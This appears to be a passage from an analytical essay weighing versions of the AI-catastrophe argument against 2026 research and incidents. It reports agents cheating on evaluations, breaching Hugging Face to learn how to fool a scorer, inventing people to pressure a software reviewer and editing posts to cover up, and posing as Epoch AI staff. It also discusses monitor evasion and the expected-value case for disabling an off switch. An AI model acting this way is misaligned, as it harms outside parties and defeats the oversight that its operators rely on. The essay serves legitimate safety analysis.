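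Mazeika and colleagues found that most models grew more averse to gaining power by coercion as they became more capable, which is the opposite of what the arbitrary-goal version of the argument would suggest. But more capable models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own values had changed. This resembles Bostrom's prediction that agents will want to keep their final goals, although the researchers say it does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

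In their most widely repeated result, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny ranking one country's people above another's when asked directly. No developer specified these rankings, so if they are real, they are evidence that training produces values nobody chose.

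The calculation behind such exchange rates can exaggerate, however. The researchers assumed that the utility of saving *N* lives in a country is

*a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *a* is how much the model cares about the number of lives and *b* reflects how much it favours that country. If two countries have the same *a* and their *b* values differ by *d*, the exchange rate is *e*<sup>*d*/*a*</sup>. The table uses an invented, modest preference of *d* = 0.5:

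| How much the model cares about numbers (*a*) | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 lives for 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 lives for 1 |
| 0.2 | 12 lives for 1 |
| 0.1 | 148 lives for 1 |

A model whose answers barely change when a question mentions a thousand people instead of ten will therefore seem to make extreme trade-offs, even if it only slightly prefers one country. The curves often fitted GPT-4o's answers very well, but that doesn't rule out this insensitivity to numbers, because a nearly flat curve can also fit well.

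A sceptic can also accept that the preferences are consistent but deny that they are goals, because a model that imitates a consistent character will give consistent answers. The experiment mostly measured which outcome a model chose in a one-letter answer, not whether it would plan to bring that outcome about. Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence against this reading. They could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity while it processed a single outcome, and the predictions improved with model size. But a model that was very good at imitating a character would also need to represent what that character likes.

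As models became more capable, their preferences also became more similar to each other, probably because companies train on much of the same text. This is further evidence against treating an AI's goals as random draws. The similarity would also mean that a fault in those preferences could appear in many companies' systems at once.

### Whether failures follow a goal

If language models have fairly consistent preferences, one might expect their failures to be consistent too. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, argue that the failures of capable models may look more like industrial accidents. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

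error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias. Variance is how much the results differ between attempts. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Researchers tested reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models often reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were again more incoherent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones.

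Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and slightly less consistent ones on the hardest questions. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, the networks' ability to aim for the right point improved faster than their ability to follow a steady path to it.

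These findings count against the arbitrary-goal version if they mean that capable systems will not pursue any goal steadily. But a high share of variance doesn't mean that. On software repairs, the researchers checked which automatic tests the model's code passed. For a single test, their measure works out as follows:

| Share of attempts that fail | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
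| 90% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

On a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. If an AI passes the test by not trying to take over, and it tries in 1% of runs, its error-incoherence is 99%, however carefully it plans each takeover attempt.

On *LessWrong*, RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that, by the paper's measure, a model with tiny errors could count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as coherent. He also thinks the paper's summary emphasises the wrong results, since in most of the experiments models became more consistent with size or stayed the same. In a reply, the paper's side accepts that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment, and suggests "cross-sample error-consistency"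 as a more precise name for what they measured.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about longer reasoning. A short chain of plausible reasoning may support only one or two of a question's possible answers, while a longer chain could support any of them. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers because of the nature of the questions, regardless of the model.

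Hägele and colleagues connect their work to misspecified objectives. They divide bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. They worry that the second gap would dominate when the objective is poor, because variance and the first gap would both shrink as models improved. If so, more capable AI would get better at pursuing the objective its developers had specified, including any mistakes in it.

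That would favour the misspecified-values version over the arbitrary-goal version. However, the experiments measure the first gap on tasks with a known right answer, where a scheming model would show no gap either.

### Automated repair of known failures

An optimist can accept that models cheat, deceive and flatter, but still expect developers to train these faults away. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI can find ways to do this. They chose ten failures with existing tests, including deception, reward hacking, power-seeking and flattery. For each failure, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models of about two to seven billion parameters.

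Chen and colleagues took several precautions. Each agent submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions. The score for each failure combined three to five tests, and a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero for that failure. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also kept one more test for each failure secret from the agents.

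The best methods improved the results on the secret test for all ten failures. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly did well when another AI questioned the models over several turns. Twenty-eight human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they could learn from about 150 attempts while the people could not revise their ideas.

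In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

These results are good evidence against a pessimistic reading of emergent misalignment, in which faults spread through a model and nobody can contain them. They also weaken the misspecified-values version of the argument wherever people can recognise bad behaviour and test for it. They affect the arbitrary-goal version less, because higher test scores don't show that a method has removed a schemer's real goal.

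Monitoring found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. In others, it copied the format of a forbidden test or disguised a banned plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the cheating produced a method that the researchers reported as a success. But like o3, these agents sometimes knew what their supervisors wanted and tried to get a high score in another way.

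Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could make developers confident in an unsafe system even if the agents never cheated. Much alignment research has no test for whether an answer is right, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with an error that neither people nor other AIs notice. Chen and colleagues agree that their own results may not extend to this kind of research.

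### Behaviour under test

Most of these experiments infer something about a goal from behaviour, which is ambiguous evidence, as Bostrom's pi calculator illustrates. Looking inside a model offers some independent evidence. For example, Vetter and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by adjusting single patterns of activity. But Li and colleagues found that a pattern from one fine-tuned model could have the opposite effect in another, so researchers do not yet have a reliable way to recognise a bad goal from a model's internal activity.

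A fault can also survive a treatment that seems to remove it. Schreiber and Goldstein retested their early-stopped models with prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1 did as well as the version trained on secure code, but Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version. They also discuss a different treatment that reduced emergent misalignment in one model from about 20% to 3%, although carefully chosen prompts could bring much of it back.

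Because the tests are artificial, they could overstate or understate how badly a model would behave in real use. A model may cheat because it takes a task for a puzzle, or behave well because it suspects it is being watched. METR admits that its story about real scientific research was contrived in a way that o3 could probably notice, and it cannot rule out that o3 would act differently if it believed the stakes were high. Chen and colleagues were concerned that models might behave well because they recognised a test, so they rejected methods that made their larger models more likely to recognise one.

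Some invented numbers show how much recognition matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous goal. If it does, it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and misbehaves half the time when it doesn't. A model without such a goal always behaves well. After ten tests with no misbehaviour, the chance that the model has the dangerous goal is:

| Share of tests that the model recognises | Remaining chance of a dangerous goal |
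|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 6% |
| All | 10% |

Ten clean results are almost conclusive in the first row and worthless in the last. More capable models will probably be better at recognising tests, so the same clean record may be weaker evidence about them. Misbehaviour in a test is easier to interpret, since a system hiding a dangerous goal would have little reason to reveal it there. Such misbehaviour usually comes from a fault that the developers can see and try to correct. Unauthorised actions outside the laboratory are less artificial, but they lack the matched controls that let researchers trace emergent misalignment to particular training data.

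## What the incidents and ordinary use of 2026 show

In the summer of 2026, capable AI agents broke into a company's systems and tried to deceive real people while working on assigned tests. The agents did this when the permitted way of completing a task seemed not to work. In everyday use the permitted way usually works, so everyday use and the incidents are evidence about different situations.

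### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws by giving tens of thousands of agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string of text. The instructions made clear that an agent would fail if it got the string any other way. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, because the specified flaw does not lead to the secret.

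*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and Redwood Research, examines what happened next. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not connect the breach to its agents until 20 July. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing without its usual safeguards against hacking.

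Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret string that answered any task. They held back because they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked from data held by Hugging Face, so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer, and for about 60 it was the main motive. Another AI system made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them in detail.

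The agents mistakenly believed that a scorer would read their records. OpenAI did not use such a scorer, so they could have earned full marks by submitting the strings. Their mistake is useful evidence about the misspecified-values version of the argument, because they thought the scoring enforced what OpenAI wanted and responded by looking for ways to deceive the scorer. A better scoring rule would not have been enough unless the agents were also unable to circumvent it.

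### What the agents knew

Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' private reasoning, found that agents often wrote that the attack was not part of their task, and found none that concluded it was. One agent described it as "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This contradicts Fortune's (2026) report in late July that the agents might not have considered what they were doing to be cheating. The finding comes from only 10 to 30 transcripts, but it is stronger evidence than o3's answers about its cheating in METR's earlier tests, because o3 gave those answers after it had cheated.

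The agents showed some concern for what people would want. One refused to take part in the attack. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third objected that emailing a researcher for access to a dataset would be social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. For most of these agents, something like *H*, the earlier measure of how much an AI minds harming people, was above zero but too small to stop the attack. No agent alerted a human, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six in which an agent considered doing so.

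Agents also helped one another. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results might help the others cheat. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests. If so, this could be goal misgeneralisation, in which a habit of cooperating that was useful in training carried over to a group that was breaking the rules.

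The incident also gives some support to instrumental convergence. In the same sample of 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in getting shared infrastructure or login details. Nobody had given them the goal of gaining access to computers, but access was useful even for something as minor as passing a test. This supports Thorstad's second claim, that agents will pursue such things, but not his third, that they will do so to a catastrophic degree. For some agents, access and survival seem to have been means to an end. One leading agent seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the attack turned up nothing it could use, and others gave up their own runs when they thought they had little left to gain.

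The behaviour began well before July. In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent spent a long time looking for a way round the restrictions. Other agents in training soon began leaving notes for one another, and some got access to the internet. The research model behind most of the July attack was in training during this period. If agents that broke the rules earned more reward, training would have reinforced the rule-breaking, and the original fault would lie in the specified objective. Nobody has publicly established that this happened. METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour.

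### A British test and later cases

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, had an incident of its own later in July. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives the following rates:

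| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The runs were not independent, since later agents used material that an earlier one had left online, so 21% is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer reviewing it. When someone questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

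AISI's agents had less reason than OpenAI's to know where the limits were, because AISI had deliberately given them access to the internet and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. It is unclear how far the agents understood that these outsiders were real people. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its scope. But in some runs an agent behaved the same way even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly.

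OpenAI's agents mostly aimed to fool an automated scorer and rarely considered hiding anything from people, but AISI's most active agent lied to people directly. AISI thinks the agent lied to complete the exercise. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and nothing in the report suggests that it had a further aim.

Researchers deliberately produced a similar case in October. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian blog post that relays a report by BleepingComputer, the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. About 40 agents then probed the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark in question, and some posed as Epoch AI staff. Trajectory Labs said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI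 could not confirm this. This case comes closest of the year's cases to the old stories about careless wishes, because the agents took an unreasonable instruction very seriously, but the instruction did not ask them to attack anything.

A case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November fits neither pattern. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* reports that an agent wrote, but never ran, scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspects that the cause was training meant to make models resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text for a model to read. The other agents broke rules to complete a task, but copying the email does not seem to have served any task. One case with an uncertain cause isn't enough to tell whether this was a confusion that would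 never have led to action or an early sign of a motive that nobody intended.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission and did not always accurately report what it had done.

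Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the same model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. OpenAI wants a model that pushes through obstacles but recognises when an obstacle is a limit somebody set on purpose. Training that rewards finished work too heavily could easily produce persistence at the expense of recognising those limits.

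This looks more like the misspecified-values version than the arbitrary-goal version, because the trouble seems to come from the balance between two things that people want. OpenAI had not overlooked the second, which was for the model to respect its limits. It tested whether the model did so and withheld it when the results were poor. Companies already test models before release, and in this case the testing worked, but it could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during such a test.

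### The everyday record

A great many people use language models every day to write letters, fix code and answer questions, and their requests are usually short and leave out nearly everything they care about. A user who asks for a shorter report does not add that its figures should stay correct, and usually does not need to. If incomplete instructions to a capable system generally led to disaster, people would have noticed by now. Everyday use is therefore good evidence against the form of the misspecified-values argument in which a machine follows the literal words of a request and ignores their obvious meaning.

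It is harder to say how often models go beyond their instructions, because developers publish few figures from conditions that resemble everyday work. One comes from the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarises the card, describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding tool. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol did. The summary does not give the number of flags, so the rate could have fallen from 2% to 1% or from 0.002% to 0.001%.

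Fewer flags could also mean that monitors caught a smaller share of the misbehaviour. OpenAI says in the same summary that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to try. In a hypothetical case where a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if it misbehaved as often. OpenAI has other evidence of improvement, including tests in which Astra respected security limits better than Sol, so at least some of the difference is probably real.

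An independent test found a change in the opposite direction. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. Both results can be true, since a model can behave better on typical coding tasks and worse in a cybersecurity exercise. An average over everyday tasks is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in unusual ones.

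Everyday use is also weak evidence about an AI's goals, since systems with quite different goals would all shorten a report properly if asked. The differences appear when respecting a limit means failing at the task, as in the July tests. People sometimes ask for impossible things in everyday use, such as asking a model to fix code that cannot work. A large public record of how models respond to those requests would be more informative than a record of their successes.

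Rare failures can be important even if almost no user sees one. Suppose people give AI agents a billion tasks a day and one in ten million leads to a serious breach of limits. That would be 100 serious breaches a day. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. An incident under investigation is not a confirmed case of an agent exceeding its authority, and we can't conclude much from the total without knowing how serious the incidents were and how many tasks the agents attempted. But the report does suggest that there may be more cases than the handful of famous ones.

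### What would tell the explanations apart

The July agents pursued tasks that people had set, but crossed limits that many of them recognised. A flawed training objective could have caused this by producing agents that care too little about what people want, so an explanation based on training is compatible with one based on the agents' motives. Some cases could instead be plain error, such as an agent that mistook a live website for part of an exercise. But error does not explain why agents wrote that an attack was out of scope and then joined it.

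These cases only partly support the arbitrary-goal version of the argument. They show that a system can correctly identify what people want and still act against it to get something nobody would value in itself, such as a pass on an impossible test. But that aim was closely connected to what training rewards, unlike the goal of Bostrom's pi calculator. The agents' concern for one another and occasional scruples also look more like distorted versions of human motives than random goals.

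Some of the missing evidence would have to come from inside the companies. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause. Experiments along the following lines could also help:

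| Experiment | One possible result | The other possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model without impossible tasks or scorers it can cheat | The behaviour disappears, so flawed training rewards probably caused it | It continues, so correct rewards are not enough |
| Give full marks for reporting that a task is impossible | Agents report it, so they mainly wanted the marks | They keep attacking, so they want something else or are following a habit |
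| Tell agents clearly that the people and systems are real | They stop, so confusion was a large part of the cause | They continue, so they give those people too little weight |
| Vary how much harm is needed to succeed | They stop at slight harm, so they have fairly strong scruples | They accept serious harm, so their scruples are very weak |

The first experiment is the most direct test of the two versions. If removing the flaws from the training rewards also removed the behaviour, developers could hope to prevent it by specifying better objectives. If agents trained on good rewards still ignored known limits, the misspecified-values version could not explain their behaviour. A capable model might recognise any of these experiments as a test. The second has a further problem, because an agent rewarded for calling a task impossible might start to say so about tasks that were merely hard.

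### How far the cases can be trusted

The best-documented incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, where developers had switched off safeguards and asked models to look for ways past defences. OpenAI's report says that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the July behaviour as unsafe, and AISI knew of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. The incidents therefore show less about everyday products, but these findings are less reassuring about the systems that companies use internally, which are often their most capable.

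Much of the evidence also came through OpenAI, the company involved. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions that METR and Redwood could examine, and it could remove non-public information from their report. METR and Redwood took no payment and stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they said so. They had only six days at OpenAI, too few to read transcripts that were often millions of words long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search them. Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Their finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people is therefore less certain than their finding that the agents attacked Hugging Face.

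People can also mistake ordinary technical failures for the work of AI agents. In November, people speculated about rogue AI after a series of failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators and the companies traced the failures to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router.

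None of the agents in these incidents came close to the power that the argument for catastrophe assumes. Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still active, and one careful reviewer stopped the attack on the software project. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. His forecast is about capability, and it assumes that future agents will be as willing to ignore limits as those of July. Their willingness will depend partly on what developers change in training, and public evidence does not yet show which changes work.

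## Which simple fixes fail under each version

People who hear the argument for AI catastrophe usually suggest a fix, such as having the AI do what people mean or keeping an off switch. Whether a fix helps depends partly on which version of the argument is right. People need a better objective in the misspecified-values version, but in the arbitrary-goal version even a perfect objective wouldn't help unless they could get the AI to pursue it.

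### Let the AI work out what people mean

One suggestion is to let the AI interpret vague requests, because a language model does this better than any formula a programmer could write. This is an objection to the premise that the AI's goals will differ from human ones.

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) argues for giving an AI its goals in ordinary language. A language agent stores its goals, plans and memories as text, and a language model uses that text to choose the agent's next action. In a simulated town that researchers at Stanford and Google built in 2023, one character's text included her wish to hold a Valentine's Day party, and the model had her invite people. Nobody had to design a mathematical reward for giving parties. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the model's common sense fills in what a request leaves out,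 and that people can read the agent's plans before anything goes wrong.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett proposes asking a language model how good an outcome is and using its answer as the value function. He thinks the complexity of human values shows only that an AI has to learn them, which rules out writing them into code by hand but is little evidence against newer methods. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda similarly noted that nobody can write a rule that picks out cats in photographs, but people can build a system that learns to.

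Against the misspecified-values version, this works well for ordinary requests. It works less well when an AI searches hard for a plan that the judge will approve. Suppose the judge approves every good plan but also, by mistake, one bad plan in 10,000, and the AI picks at random from the approved plans. The risk then depends on how rare good plans are:

| Share of plans that are good | Share of approved plans that are bad |
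|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 99% |

The same judge is reliable when the task is writing a letter but nearly useless when hardly any plan would achieve the task. The AI in this example isn't trying to fool anyone, and the results would be worse if it were.

Yudkowsky raised a different problem with Barnett's proposal. Nobody can connect an AI directly to an abstract function, because something physical has to supply the answers. If a person supplies them by pressing a button, an AI that wants the button pressed could drug the person or take the button. Barnett replied that he expects supervisors to stay in control, because checking a plan is usually easier than producing one and people can check with the help of tools that have no goals of their own. METR's tests give Yudkowsky's worry some support, since o3 replaced a scoring function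 with one that always reported a perfect result. But METR had left the scoring function within the model's reach, and a developer could protect a judge much better.

#### Phoning a stranger

A commenter on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* summarised both sides. In this summary, Yudkowsky holds that human values are a small target that an AI is unlikely to hit by chance, while Barnett holds that a program can now include an instruction to ask GPT what is good, which takes very few bits. Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate.

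Another participant answered that an equally short program could tell an AI to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up what is good. Phoning a stranger wouldn't solve the alignment problem, and neither would phoning a moral philosopher, because good answers help only if someone can make the AI act on them.

Defenders of Barnett's view replied that phoning a person fails for other reasons. The person is slower and less capable than the AI, knows little about the decision, and couldn't take in all the relevant information even if the AI sent it. They argued that none of this applies to a language model inside the system. One defender compared consulting such a model to calling someone as clever as the caller, who is plugged into the caller's brain and shares their train of thought. On this view, developers are no longer in the position of the programmers in Bensinger's story, because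 they build systems from parts that already contain the relevant concepts and can try to point the system at those concepts. The same defender conceded that doing so is hard with present methods.

This reply answers the comparison as far as knowledge is concerned, because an internal judge would have the context that a stranger lacks and would improve as the rest of the system improved. But a system can contain knowledge without using it to choose its goals, as Bostrom's pi calculator would. Stating a language agent's goals in text doesn't guarantee much either, because developers now also train the underlying model to complete tasks, which can give it habits that no instruction mentions. When METR asked o3 not to cheat, the request made almost no difference.

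Critics of MIRI can still ask how anyone knows that a model only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. One of them pointed out in the same thread that GPT-4 is useful because, for a system that acts by producing text, predicting a helpful answer is nearly the same as giving one. People may also acquire many of their values by first learning what others expect.

Another participant accepted that current models do care about people's preferences. On this view, the unsolved problem is getting powerful AIs to care *robustly*, which has at least three parts:

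- The AI should not also care about other things, such as accurate prediction.
- Its concern should carry over correctly to new situations, and should not turn into a desire for human approval.
- The concern should survive much stronger optimisation, for example when the model runs for a long time as part of an agent.

The participant also said it would be encouraging if users could not trick models into ignoring their limits, even without extra filters on inputs and outputs. I think this frames the disagreement better than asking whether GPT-4 "really" cares, because researchers can test some of it. A judge that understands human values helps with the second part, because it can score behaviour in a wide range of simulated situations. But it does little to rule out a competing goal that produces the same behaviour in all of them.

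### Write a longer list of rules or values

If an objective leaves out something important, the obvious fix is to add it. This fix also challenges the premise that the AI's goals will differ from human ones. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump shows the weakness of patching omissions one at a time, but a list could be much longer, and an AI could interpret it more intelligently than the pump can.

The main current example is Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. It is more than 20,000 words long and includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. But most of it explains what Anthropic wants and why, so that Claude can apply the reasons to cases nobody foresaw instead of following a list of commands literally.

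Marklund and colleagues include rewards based on a constitution among the objectives their results cover. They suggest that specifying a single outcome in their coding example might take terabytes, while a 20,000-word document takes up about 120 kilobytes as plain text. But the model that interprets the document has also learned about people from an enormous amount of other writing, so the document's length is a poor measure of how much information the resulting objective contains.

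The AI researcher Richard Loosemore gave a more general defence of long lists. He imagined an AI that checks each plan against thousands of weak constraints, none of them decisive alone. A plan to put everybody on a dopamine drip would violate so many constraints that the AI would adopt it only if nearly all of them failed together. This is a powerful protection if the constraints fail independently. If there are 1,000 of them and each is right 90% of the time, a majority would practically never be wrong. But if one underlying fault makes most of them wrong together in 1% of cases, the AI gets those cases wrong however many constraints it has. Loosemore's critics also pointed out that people disagree about many moral questions, so some constraints will always conflict and the AI will need a way to decide between them.

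Neither the constitution nor Loosemore's constraints would help if the AI pursued a goal other than the one specified. A constitution is part of the specified objective, and an AI that had learned a different goal could know everything in it without following it. Loosemore answered that his kind of AI, like people, wouldn't have a single goal that overrode everything else. That is an objection to the premise that capable AI will pursue a goal consistently, and it depends on whether training produces his kind of AI.

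Anthropic seems to have written the constitution with this problem in mind. When priorities conflict, it asks Claude to put broad safety, which mainly means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI, ahead of even its other ethical values. It asks this because training is imperfect and might have given Claude mistaken values without anyone noticing. This is a sensible response to the arbitrary-goal version, because an AI that had learned only this priority would let people correct the rest. But training still has to instil the priority, and the constitution can't show that it has.

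### Give it a small task

Soares, one of the argument's best-known proponents, was sceptical about long lists of moral instructions. In a 2017 talk quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he argued that safety-critical software needs precision and recommended a version of this fix, in which developers begin with "limited-scope goals" before trying to solve all of morality.

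Giving an AI a small task challenges the premise that its goal gives it a reason to take control, since the world's resources are of little use for booking a restaurant table. Under the misspecified-values version, a small task helps because extreme measures would do less to advance a faulty objective, and because people can check a small result more easily. Barnett expects AIs in the near future to fill a cauldron without causing a flood, and experience with language models so far supports this.

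However, a small task does not guarantee modest methods. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 only had to pass a test, but about 700 of them attacked another company's computers to improve their chances. Developers can limit the AI's methods or tell it to settle for a result that is good enough. The second fix works only if the AI stops when it reaches that level, as Bostrom's paperclip checker showed.

The arbitrary-goal version raises a more basic difficulty, because we can infer little about the size of an AI's learned goal from the size of its assigned task. An ambitious employee may do a dull assignment well to get promoted, and a scheming AI would treat a restaurant booking the same way.

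Defenders can reply that training on small tasks might produce an AI that cares only about small tasks. If developers never reward it for anything that takes more than an hour, it has little reason to develop plans for the next century. This is plausible, and an advantage of limited systems. But customers want AIs that can run projects for weeks, and a series of separate one-hour tasks won't always replace such a project.

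### Keep an off switch

An off switch that always worked would protect people from an AI with any goal, as long as they noticed the danger in time. The premise that the AI could take control would then be false. But with a very capable AI, the switch works only if the AI lets people use it. Letting them do so is part of what researchers mean by corrigibility.

An AI whose goal doesn't mention shutdown has a reason to resist being shut down, as Omohundro's chess robot does. Suppose an AI gets 10 points for finishing a task and nothing if somebody switches it off first, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 8 points. If it disables the switch and loses 0.1 points for the effort, its expected score is 9.9.

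An obvious remedy is to reward the AI for shutting down. The table assumes that provoking somebody into pressing the switch also costs 0.1 points:

| Points for being switched off | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Provoke somebody into pressing it | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9.9 | −0.1 | Disables it |
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | Leaves it alone |
| 12 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 11.9 | Gets itself switched off |

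With these numbers, the AI leaves the switch alone only if the reward is between 9.5 and about 10.1 points. The right reward also changes with the AI's prospects, so developers would have to keep adjusting it. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues examined ways to automate this adjustment so that the AI is always indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch. But they found that an indifferent AI has no reason to repair a broken switch or to make sure that any new AI it builds has one.

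#### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) instead models a robot that aims to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. If *U* is the action's value to the person, acting at once is worth the average of *U* and switching off is worth 0. A person who never makes mistakes allows the action only when *U* is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never lower than either alternative. The robot leaves the switch alone because the person's decision gives it information about *U*.

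The result becomes weaker if people make mistakes. Suppose a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 10. The robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*, which is above one half, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. Acting at once is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and waiting is worth 10(*p* − *e*), so waiting is better when

*e* < 1 − *p*.

In other words, the robot defers only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is:

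| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Highest error rate at which it would wait |
|---|---|
| 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 1% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% |

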